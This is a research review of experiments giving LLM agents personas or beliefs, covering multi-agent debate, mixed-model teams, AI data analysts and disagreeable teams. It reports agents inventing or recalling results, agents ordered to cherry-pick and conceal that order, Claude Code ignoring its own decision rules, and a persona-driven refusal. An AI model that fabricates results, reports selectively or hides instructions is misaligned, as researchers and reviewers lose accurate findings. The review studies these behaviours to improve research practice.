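Ferreira and colleagues suggest that adopting almost any persona takes up resources that a small model needs for the task. They call this a "capacity tax." The explanation broadly fits their results, because the loss was smaller in more capable models and almost absent on arithmetic, which was easy for most of the models.

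Other details in the paper fit less well. The amount by which individual personas hurt performance varied over a range of 21 points, so the choice of persona matters a great deal. The near-identical trios were also not a neutral sample, because they consisted mostly of characters who judge everything by a single measure. The pool includes a financier who cares only about return on investment and an auditor who treats every input as a budget item. Such personas could be unusually harmful because of the values they give the model, however similar they are to one another. A cleaner test would give all three members the same persona and repeat this for each of the fifty personas.

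Some models' results are hard to explain by capacity. Ministral-3-8B got 98% of the arithmetic right alone and 96% in a debate among clones, but 54% with personas. Phi-4 improved from 66% among clones to 93% with personas. A model that can do the sums without a persona presumably still can with one, so the personas may have changed how these models set out their work or stated their answers. For example, an agent told to reply with a koan may never state an answer that a scoring program can find. Ministral alone accounts for about a third of the average loss on common-sense questions.

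The comparison with clones is also flawed. The persona teams all ran at a temperature of 1.0, while the debating clones used temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. Ferreira and colleagues found that this difference changed the results of votes by 0.4 points or less on average, but they didn't check its effect in debates, where a garbled early answer can mislead the other members. The temperature difference probably doesn't explain a loss of 7 points, but it could explain some of the smaller losses.

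Evidence from single agents is mixed too. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas lowered MMLU scores across six models, and the shortest personas lowered them least, as expected if a persona takes up capacity. Ferreira and colleagues found almost no effect of length, but their personas were all between 11 and 19 words long, so they were unlikely to detect one.

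Personas do not harm every small model, and they can help a small model while harming a larger one. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points under each of ten personas, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy. It is safer to conclude that a persona's effect on a small model is hard to predict but usually harmful.

### Whether abler models escape the cost

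In Ferreira's experiment, more able models tended to handle personas better (rank correlation 0.46, p = .027). Ten of the 23 models averaged at least 85% when working alone on school mathematics, academic questions and common sense. On those three tasks, the most varied persona teams scored an average of 1.0 point lower than debating clones when they ran on one of these ten models, and 4.2 points lower on one of the other thirteen. With the ten stronger models, persona teams also came within 0.3 points of the vote.

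This is good evidence that the harm shrinks, but not that capacity is the reason. A capable model is confident about most of the questions it gets right, so any disturbance will change fewer of its answers. The trend is also towards no effect rather than a benefit.

The apparent exception is Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the experiment. Its persona team beat its vote on academic questions (87% to 83%) and common sense (91% to 89%), leads of four questions and two. The team lost to the vote on school mathematics (94% to 96%) and biographies (58.7% to 69.0%). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the most accurate model when answering alone, and its persona team did slightly worse than its debating clones on academic questions and common sense. Ferreira and colleagues call the Llama-4-Scout result an anecdote.

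*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found a similar trend in single agents. Personas changed accuracy on reasoning tasks most in models with 7 billion parameters, and hardly at all in models with 14 billion. But personas affected how well models of every size followed explicit instructions.

That second effect persists in much stronger models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared real chatbot requests in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as a cardiologist, with copies that omitted the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The role reduced the share of responses that met the constraints in all eight models, by 20 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 17 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Within the Qwen3.5 family,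 the drop grew from 25 points in the 4-billion-parameter model to 29 in the 397-billion-parameter model.

The same roles often improved the substance of the work. A judge model scored the responses against checklists, and GPT-5.4's score for expert depth rose by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for expert depth barely changed, and its score for producing complete, usable work fell by 4.7 points. So a persona may well help on open-ended tasks that Ferreira's experiment leaves out, but the benefit depends on the model. The danger for research teams is that an agent with a strong persona might write a more expert analysis while ignoring an instruction to report every test it ran.

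*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether personas improve factual accuracy in frontier models. It covered six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though all six are now well behind the best. Each model answered 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 25 times per question under each prompt. Telling a model that it was a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved on MMLU-Pro with all five expert personas tested there, including by 8.9 points with the engineer persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show the same gain.

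Some personas in this experiment hurt performance because the model followed them faithfully. When prompted to act as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 10 or 11 of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A model faithfully playing a sceptic could similarly refuse to accept any result.

None of these experiments gives a frontier model a temperament. Expert personas describe what a model knows, and Ferreira's personas mostly describe what kind of character it is. A few of his fifty do have habits like those of working scientists, such as a forensic pathologist who reasons backwards from a failure and a safety inspector who looks for single points of failure. But he and his colleagues chose teams for how different their descriptions were, not for how well they suited the task. They also used questions with known answers,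 which give an enthusiast no new hypothesis to pursue and a methodologist no study to check. Their experiment is strong evidence against giving small models eccentric personas to answer such questions, but much weaker evidence about a team of a sceptic, an enthusiast and a methodologist that runs on a good model and examines a real dataset.

### Teams of different ages, sexes and occupations

In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), Muralidharan, Kwak and An varied agents' identities instead of their thinking styles, and found a similar pattern. They assigned each agent a gender, an age group, an ethnicity and a white- or blue-collar occupation. The agents ran on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Some teams were flat, and their members debated as equals and then voted. Others were hierarchical,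 and a leader gave each member instructions and made the final decision.

Adding personas lowered scores by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical teams, compared with teams of the same size and structure without personas. Without personas, flat teams scored about 5 points higher than hierarchical teams, so the smaller loss doesn't make hierarchy the better design. Among flat teams with personas, accuracy on common-sense questions rose modestly as the members' identities became more varied. This matches Ferreira's ladder, where personas lowered accuracy and making them more different recovered some of the loss.

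The effect also depended on the task. Personas made flat teams less accurate on common-sense questions and on questions about social situations, but more accurate at recognising veiled hate speech. In hierarchical teams, the effects on the social and hate-speech tasks were reversed. Some of these differences may be noise. Muralidharan and colleagues mark every result in this breakdown as statistically significant, including one with a t-statistic of −0.25, which is far too small to be significant.

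They then had GPT-4o rate 2,500 of the teams' conversations. Flat teams with varied personas scored higher than flat teams without them on understanding, collaboration, coherence, reasoning and confidence in the final answer, even though their answers were less accurate on average. GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately with human annotators' ratings (0.42). Still, the result is a warning for anyone who judges a mixed team by its discussion, because varied personas can make a debate look more thorough without making its conclusion more likely to be right.

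### Different models in one team

Using different models might make agents disagree when prompts don't. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams, each with three different models, and had each team debate for three rounds. They compared each debate with a vote among nine answers, three from each of the team's models.

The debates averaged 88.4% on the four tasks with fixed answers and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Repeating the comparison with new questions gave a difference of 0.93 points. The median difference was zero, so the typical debate did as well as the vote.

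Mixing different models helped. When a majority of members began with the wrong answer, mixed teams corrected it in 63.7% of cases, compared with 42.9% for teams of clones. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by 10 points or more, but a vote among the same models beat the best member more often and by a larger margin. The members' ability mattered most. Debates among three strong models averaged 93.7%, compared with 75.6% for three weak ones.

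There were two small exceptions. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher when they debated than when they voted. Teams of five agents from four models, with the weakest model used twice, scored 2.8 points higher on academic questions. Each result is significant on its own, but among so many comparisons one or two would probably look significant by chance. The first exception still deserves a follow-up because teams in current research systems use only strong models.

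### Choosing a model for each role

Ferreira's teams used either different personas or different models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, combined different roles with different models and chose afresh for every question which model should play which role. They call the procedure Meta-Debate. It has three steps:

1. Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large each write a trial response for every role.
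2. All three models score every response from 1 to 5, using criteria that another language model has drafted for that role.
3. The model with the highest average score for a role gets it, and the actual debate begins. One model can win several roles.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to two kinds of debate. Liang's has an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge. In the other, the roles are methods of reasoning: working step by step, starting from a general principle, and writing a program. The table shows accuracy on the full GPQA set of 448 questions.

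| Who fills the roles | Affirmative, negative and judge | Three methods of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Best of three random assignments | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Meta-Debate | 59.2% | 66.3% |

The gain over the best single-model team was 5 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Mixing the models was not enough by itself, since random assignment did not reliably help.

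One of the paper's examples shows how the procedure can ensure that debaters play their assigned roles. One candidate for the negative side agreed with the affirmative side's wrong answer and scored 2, while another challenged it, proposed the right answer and scored 5. Personas alone don't ensure this, because a model that is bad at disagreeing still keeps the role.

But the affirmative side's scores also depend on accuracy, including whether the response "arrives at the right answer". Meta-Debate may therefore work mainly by finding the model that has already solved the question, rather than by matching temperaments to roles. It also needs a lot of extra computation, since three models and three roles require nine trial responses and nine rounds of scoring before the debate starts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not compare their system with a vote that uses the same amount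 of computation. The trial responses would make that comparison easy, since most of them already contain an answer. If a vote among those answers, or the answer with the highest score, did as well as the full procedure, the roles and the debate would have added nothing.

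## AI data analysts told to believe or doubt a hypothesis

An agent that analyses a dataset has more to decide than one that answers exam questions. It has to choose what to measure, whose data to include and which statistical model to fit, and a temperament could affect all of these choices. Three experiments from 2026, with designs borrowed from studies of human researchers, gave AI analysts different beliefs about a hypothesis and compared what they found.

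### Human teams with the same data

In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. For *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players.

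In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, using survey data from many countries. Most of the participants had taught data analysis, yet their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20 of these teams and found that about 22% of their statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 19% showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect.

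Opposite findings don't require a mistake. Suppose the data cover two countries in two years:

| | Immigrants in the population | Support for social policy |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, 1996 | 5% | 70% |
| Country A, 2016 | 10% | 66% |
| Country B, 1996 | 15% | 80% |
| Country B, 2016 | 20% | 76% |

One analyst fits a straight line through all four points and finds that support rises by 0.64 percentage points for each extra point of immigration. Another compares each country only with its own past and finds that support falls by 0.8 points. Both methods are standard. The first result may only reflect country B's long-standing support for welfare. The second method removes that difference, but its result may reflect something other than immigration that changed over the twenty years.

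Some of the disagreement may also arise because teams answered different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the immigration dataset had two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy. Immigration could raise support for one policy and lower it for another, so two teams with opposite findings could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. An organiser can rule out this kind of disagreement by fixing the estimand, the exact quantity everyone must estimate.

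Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' choices in detail, but those choices explained very little of the variation. The researchers' prior beliefs were another possible cause, since people who expect a certain answer may find reasons to prefer the analysis that gives it. According to Bertran and colleagues, neither study found a strong link between those beliefs and the results analysts reported.

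Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reported that teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects on support, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reported that other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the link between views and estimates to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against it. After they corrected the error, the link was no longer statistically significant. It is therefore doubtful that belief biased the human analysts at all.

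### Believing compared with cherry-picking

People bring their own beliefs to such a study, but an experimenter can assign beliefs to AI agents at random. Bertran and colleagues did this with three hypotheses and fixed the estimand for each. The first was the hypothesis about referees. The second, tested on data from a randomised trial, was that AI assistance makes programmers take longer over a task. The third was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely.

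The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, and each received one of five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one sceptical and one enthusiastic. The other two went beyond stating a belief and told the agent to search exhaustively for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, use one-sided tests, and present the most supportive result it could defend as its main finding. The stronger of these also told the agent to keep this instruction out of its report and ordered it, in capital letters, to maximise the evidence by whatever means.

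In pilot runs, some agents invented their results or recalled published ones from training, so Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The table gives the share that failed.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 8% | 21% |
| Neutral | 5% | 23% |
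| Enthusiastic | 3% | 22% |
| Seek confirmation | 41% | 53% |
| Seek confirmation, stronger version | 48% | 57% |

Sceptics and enthusiasts failed the audit about as often as neutral agents, so an assigned belief did not by itself make the work worse by the auditor's standards. Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the auditor, failed least often. The auditor may have been lenient towards its own model, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work than the other three models.

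Runs given the stronger confirmation-seeking prompt declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. This gap reflects obedience to an order to cherry-pick much more than it reflects temperament. Sceptics and enthusiasts differed only modestly, and in the referee and programming analyses, their p-values were almost indistinguishable from those of neutral agents. Since the enthusiastic prompt also mentioned a paper for a top journal, the effect of belief alone may be even smaller.

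The audit narrowed the gap between the extremes but did not close it, even though the auditor could read about the analyses the agent had tried and discarded. A reader of the final report would have had less information.

### A hundred models for each agent

Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect of belief. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for agents that write and run code. The study covered four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. On the first two questions, the opposed agents disagreed about the direction of the effect, and on the other two, they disagreed about whether it existed.

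Each side had 20 agents per question. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round and using the results to plan the next round. It then chose one of the 100 models as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On immigration, the two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, meaning they disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. Miao and colleagues report a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The human figure comes from the data behind Borjas and Breznau's paper, and the problem that Auspurg and Brüderl found may affect it too. The 72% is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the agents (p = 0.00018) does not depend on the human data.

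The agents' opposing findings also looked more certain than those of the human teams. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and analysts usually call a result significant when its z-statistic is above 1.96 or below -1.96. The two sides' average z-statistics differed by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Belief also produced a gap when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, and when all of them had to estimate the same quantity.

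Most of the final reports passed review. Another agent first checked each analysis and, where necessary, corrected how it calculated uncertainty. The AI reviewer then passed 86% of the reports. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers agreed with one another only somewhat more than they would by chance. The human and AI reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 that the agent had left out, so they could not detect selective reporting.

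### How a belief turned into a result

The agents had logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could see when the two sides' results diverged. In the first round, their average results were nearly the same on all four questions. The gap then widened each round as the agents explored different analyses, and again when they selected their final result. Both exploration and selection contributed substantially on every question.

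In one pair of transcripts, two agents responded differently to similar results. Both ran similar simple models and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent noted a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent attributed the result to differences between countries and decided to control for them, which was reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent would have had the same reason to do so.

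Miao and colleagues pooled the models from both sides with those from 20 neutral agents to map the available choices. After review, 4,392 models remained, and 71% of them gave a negative effect. The choice of immigration measure made the biggest difference to the conclusion. Models that used the flow of new immigrants had 5.3 times the odds of a positive conclusion, after adjusting for other choices, while those that used the stock of immigrants already in the country had about a ninth of the odds. The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the anti-immigration agents' odds of using flows. Across all the mapped choices, each side tended to favour those that suited its belief (rank correlation 0.72).

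No single choice decided the result, and the two sides' estimates overlapped heavily. Agents with a strong belief still did recognisable data analysis, but they examined unexpected results more critically.

### The m-value

A p-value can't reveal this kind of selection. It indicates how surprising a result would be if there were no effect and the analyst had planned only this one analysis. Miao and colleagues propose a second number, the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the sound analyses that someone could have run on the same data. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from that set,

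m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

In the invented blood pressure trial, the enthusiast reported a fall of 4 points and the sceptic a fall of 2.4. Suppose there are 200 sound analyses of the trial, and only 4 of them find a fall of 4 points or more. The enthusiast's m-value is then 2 × 4/200 = 0.04, while the p-value, calculated from the confidence interval, is about 0.014. The result is statistically significant, but hardly any other sound analysis finds a fall that large. If 90 of the 200 analyses find a fall of 2.4 points or less, the sceptic's m-value is 2 × 90/200 = 0.90, so that estimate is close to the median.

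If researchers reported analyses at random, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues used the 4,392 models as the reference set for 897 analyses by the human immigration teams, and found that 13.5% had m-values below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which could also produce unusual results without any selection.

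A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. If 196 of the 200 analyses of the blood pressure trial mishandled the dropouts in the same way, the four that handled them properly would look extreme. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the reference set. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with Codex on GPT-5.4, and the two sets agreed on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but both models could still make the same analytic choices that a specialist in the field would reject.

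For the m-value, Miao and colleagues included agents with strong, opposed beliefs because these agents might try analyses that a neutral agent would never consider, and so reveal more of the range. This is a more modest goal than finding the truth. The mapping cost about $100 in total. Their experiment does not settle whether the same number of neutral agents would have covered the range equally well.

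### A belief that left the estimates alone

Alizadeh and colleagues returned to the immigration hypothesis with newer models, running Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times with each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, and another began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third told the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported.

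| Agent | Neutral prompt | Assigned belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The assigned belief barely affected the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The small rises in support could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest effect. For Claude Code, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in support runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

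Alizadeh and colleagues report that the belief reorganised the agents' methods, but none of the individual changes was statistically detectable. Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often controlled for lasting differences between countries and between years. If about half the runs make a certain choice under both prompts, chance will produce a difference of more than 31 percentage points about once in twenty comparisons. There were 193 choices to compare, and one of the biggest changes, Claude Code's inclusion of Italy, was 37.5 points. The two agents' changes were also uncorrelated. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that each agent reacts to a belief in its own way, but random noise would also produce uncorrelated changes.

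The agents varied considerably even without an assigned belief. With the neutral prompt, two of Claude Code's statistical models typically shared about 45% of their analytic choices, about the same as two models from the human teams. Two of Codex's models typically shared about 70%. Codex matched the human teams in the number of models it ran, but its models differed less from each other, so Alizadeh and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as matching human diversity. A designer who wants varied analyses can get them from identical copies of Claude Code without assigning temperaments.

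Telling Claude Code to select supporting results raised the share of its verdicts in favour of the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. Its estimates changed much less. The share of its statistical models with a significant negative effect rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the bias entered at the last step, when the agent turned dozens of estimates into one verdict.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of the six policies. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had such a rule, and none of those 11 runs ended in support. Under the order to select, 8 plans had one, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. But 18 of the 20 runs ended in support, so at least 6 of the 8 with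 a rule did too, and missing rules can't be the main explanation. Claude Code seems instead to have written rules and then ignored them, since the number of conclusions that quoted the plan's rule fell from 10 to 2.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Miao and colleagues found that an assigned belief changed the estimates, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that it didn't, although both used the same series of surveys to study immigration and welfare. One possible reason is that Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models, which may be harder to sway (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rather than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4). But Claude Opus 4.7 was not very resistant to pressure in general, given how it responded to the order to select.

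The prompts differed more than their short descriptions suggest. Miao and colleagues told agents on both sides to analyse the data from their own perspective and trust their judgement about "which findings are most credible and important", and told them to recall that perspective at the start of each of the ten rounds. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, at the top of a long set of instructions that included "Do not tune results". They also compared believers with neutral agents, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed sides. If opposed beliefs shift results by equal amounts in opposite directions, the gap between believers and neutral agents should be half the gap between the two sides.

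The biggest difference between the experiments is probably what the agents had to do. Alizadeh's agents wrote a plan before they analysed any data and were told to carry it out as written. Miao's agents saw the results of each round before they designed the next. In the first round, before they had any results to react to, their beliefs made almost no difference, as in Alizadeh's experiment.

The studies also measured outcomes differently. Miao and colleagues compared the one result each agent picked, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, so an agent's preference for one result over another didn't affect their measure.

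An agent that must choose one result from 100 has a lot of room to pick one that fits its belief. If 100 results are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the lowest about 2.5 below. In Miao's reference set, the middle 95% of the effects covered a range of 0.040, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.010. Two opposed agents that always picked the most extreme result could therefore end up about 0.05 apart without exploring different analyses. The actual gap was 0.020, which suggests that the agents leaned towards their beliefs, but less than they could have. The calculation is rough because the models in one run resemble one another and probably vary less than the whole set.

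Bertran's results fit this explanation reasonably well. The agents had to report a main result and were free to search for it, but only those given confirmation-seeking prompts were told to search widely, and only those prompts had a large effect. Bertran and colleagues also gave some agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. These agents' estimates clustered around the human team's, so a detailed plan can leave an analyst of any temperament little room to change the answer.

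Settling this would require rerunning Miao's prompts with half of the agents made to name their main analysis before seeing any results. If the gap disappeared for that half, the cause would be the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Until then, the safest assumption is that a belief can bias an agent that tries several analyses and chooses among them, but has much less effect on one that has to follow a plan.

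### Whether opposed analysts cancel out

If a designer pairs two analysts with opposite beliefs and averages their estimates, their biases fully cancel only if they are equal in size. Suppose the true effect is 10. If one analyst reports 13 and the other reports 7, the average is exactly right. If the second analyst reports 9 instead, the average is 11.

| First analyst's bias | Second analyst's bias | Bias of the average |
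|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0 |
| +3 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 | −0.5 | +1.25 |

In the second row, averaging is no better than using the second analyst alone, and in the third it is worse. When two biases have opposite signs, the average is closer to the truth than the better analyst only if the larger bias is less than three times the smaller. But the designer doesn't know the biases, and so can't tell which analyst is better.

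Any two analysts' biases can be split into a part they share and an equal and opposite part. Biases of +3 and −1, for example, are a shared +1 with 2 added for one analyst and subtracted for the other. Averaging cancels the opposite parts but leaves the shared part, however many pairs of analysts are included. Two agents running on the same language model probably share some of their bias.

The scrambled data allow a partial check, since the right answer there is zero. If one side averaged +0.004 and the other −0.004, pooling them would give the right answer. If they averaged +0.007 and −0.001, pooling would leave an error of +0.003. Both cases produce the gap of 0.008, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart. As long as the two averages fall on opposite sides of zero, the pooled error must be smaller than half the gap, or 0.004, so pooling would at least improve on the more biased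 side.

This is hard to apply to real data for two reasons. A single shuffle of about 107 combinations of country and year will leave some association by chance, which agents on both sides could correctly detect. Averaging over many shuffles would be a better check. The gap was also two and a half times as large on the real data, so biases measured on scrambled data may be too small to use as corrections.

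The errors of a sceptic and an enthusiast are even less likely to cancel out than those of agents that favour opposite directions. An anti-immigration agent looks for a negative effect and a pro-immigration agent for a positive one, so they can err on either side of zero. A sceptic only looks for reasons to think there is no effect. If there is none, the sceptic may report 0 and the enthusiast 4, and their average of 2 is wrong. If the true effect is 4, the sceptic may report 2 and the enthusiast 6, and their average is right. Such a team could therefore estimate real effects well but still report effects that don't exist.

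Designers should also average the analysts' estimates rather than their verdicts. A vote between equal numbers of committed believers and doubters may end in a tie regardless of the data, and in Alizadeh's experiment Claude Code's verdicts changed greatly while the estimates behind them hardly changed. A designer who pools estimates can write the decision rule beforehand and have ordinary code apply it.

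Neutral agents are the obvious alternative to an opposed pair, because they have no assigned bias to cancel. They may still share the model's own bias, but so does the pair. Miao and colleagues already had neutral agents analyse the real immigration data. Running the same number of neutral agents alongside the opposed pairs on many scrambled datasets would show which group's average comes closer to zero.

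## Disagreeable members and standing critics

The data analysts worked alone, so a sceptic among them could affect only its own report. In a team whose members talk to one another, a sceptic can also challenge what colleagues propose. These challenges might keep the team from adopting a bad idea, but they might also keep it from reaching any decision.

### Teams of unkind agents

In psychology, agreeableness is the tendency to trust other people and cooperate with them. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, made whole teams of agents more or less agreeable and measured how much work they finished.

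Keluskar and colleagues built their prompts from seven pairs of opposite adjectives on a standard personality scale, with a qualifier such as "very" to set the strength. The disagreeable prompt describes the agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and as very distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The agreeable prompt uses the opposites, and baseline teams had no personality prompt. Since the disagreeable prompt reads like a list of insults, they also wrote a neutral version: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy." Every member of a team got the same prompt.

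The teams did three kinds of task:

- Coding: three agents wrote a small game together, in up to five rounds of planning, discussion and programming. There were five such tasks.
- Research: five agents read an introduction to a topic and developed a research idea through open discussion. There were 15 tasks, with 30 runs per condition.
- Bargaining: a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a product. There were 50 tasks, with 100 runs per condition.

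The agents ran on GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of December 2026. For coding and research, a language model judged how many milestones each team had completed. This measures progress on the task, but a team can complete many milestones even if its research idea is wrong.

| Model | Coding: baseline | Coding: disagreeable | Coding: neutral wording | Research: baseline | Research: disagreeable | Research: neutral wording |
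|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

The disagreeable prompt cut GPT-4o's research milestones by two thirds, DeepSeek's by 40% and Grok-3's by 30%, but did not change Claude's. In coding, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by what the teams had to produce, since research ideas come out of the discussion itself, while code has to run however rudely the team members speak to each other.

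This is plausible, but the coding results are weaker evidence for it than they look. The confidence intervals are wide, as expected with ten runs per condition. For GPT-4o, the interval extends from a small improvement to a loss of nearly one and a half standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable harm. Keluskar and colleagues add that code quality did not fall, but GPT-4o's baseline code already scored 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so its score could not have fallen. Claude's steady research score and Grok-3's coding loss also suggest that the choice of model matters about as much as the kind of task.

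The insults probably didn't do the damage. Another model labelled the agents' coding messages and found hostile language in 43% of the passages from Claude's disagreeable teams ("Listen up, you incompetent fool") and in none from GPT-4o's. Yet Claude's teams lost nothing in research, while GPT-4o's lost the most. With all four models, agents in disagreeable teams accepted each other's contributions less often, which would leave a team with little to build on. These acknowledgements fell to between 5% and 7% of everything the agents did in their messages, compared with 56% in GPT-4o's baseline teams.

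The same problem is easier to see in bargaining. Disagreeable agents on GPT-4o moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as baseline agents (95%), but they reached a deal in only 1% of runs, compared with 37% for baseline agents. Agreeable agents on GPT-4o reached a deal in 71% of runs. That readiness to agree is useful when selling remote controls, but it would be worrying in a reviewer.

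The losses don't seem to come from simply giving agents personas, which hurt performance in the debate experiments. Keluskar and colleagues also varied conscientiousness and openness in the coding task, and neither had a significant effect on milestones. Conscientiousness, which covers being organised and careful, is the closest of these traits to a methodologist's temperament. Highly conscientious teams completed more milestones than baseline with Claude and fewer with the other three models, but these differences could all be due to chance.

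### Asking for a sceptic and getting none

The neutral prompt is much closer than the insults to what a designer would write for a sceptic, but it produced almost no open disagreement. Keluskar and colleagues measured disagreements as a share of all questions, suggestions and disagreements in three models' coding messages. For GPT-4o and Grok-3, the share was about half with the insulting adjectives and zero with the neutral wording. DeepSeek hardly disagreed under either prompt (11% and 13%), and responded to the insults mainly by making more suggestions.

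An agent can have "skeptical of consensus" in its instructions and still never contradict anyone. Keluskar and colleagues point out that developers train these models to be cooperative, and a mild description may be too weak to overcome that. The wording may also be at fault, because it describes an attitude without telling the agent to do anything, such as name the assumption most likely to be false before accepting a result. Such an instruction might well get more objections from the same model, but this experiment didn't test one.

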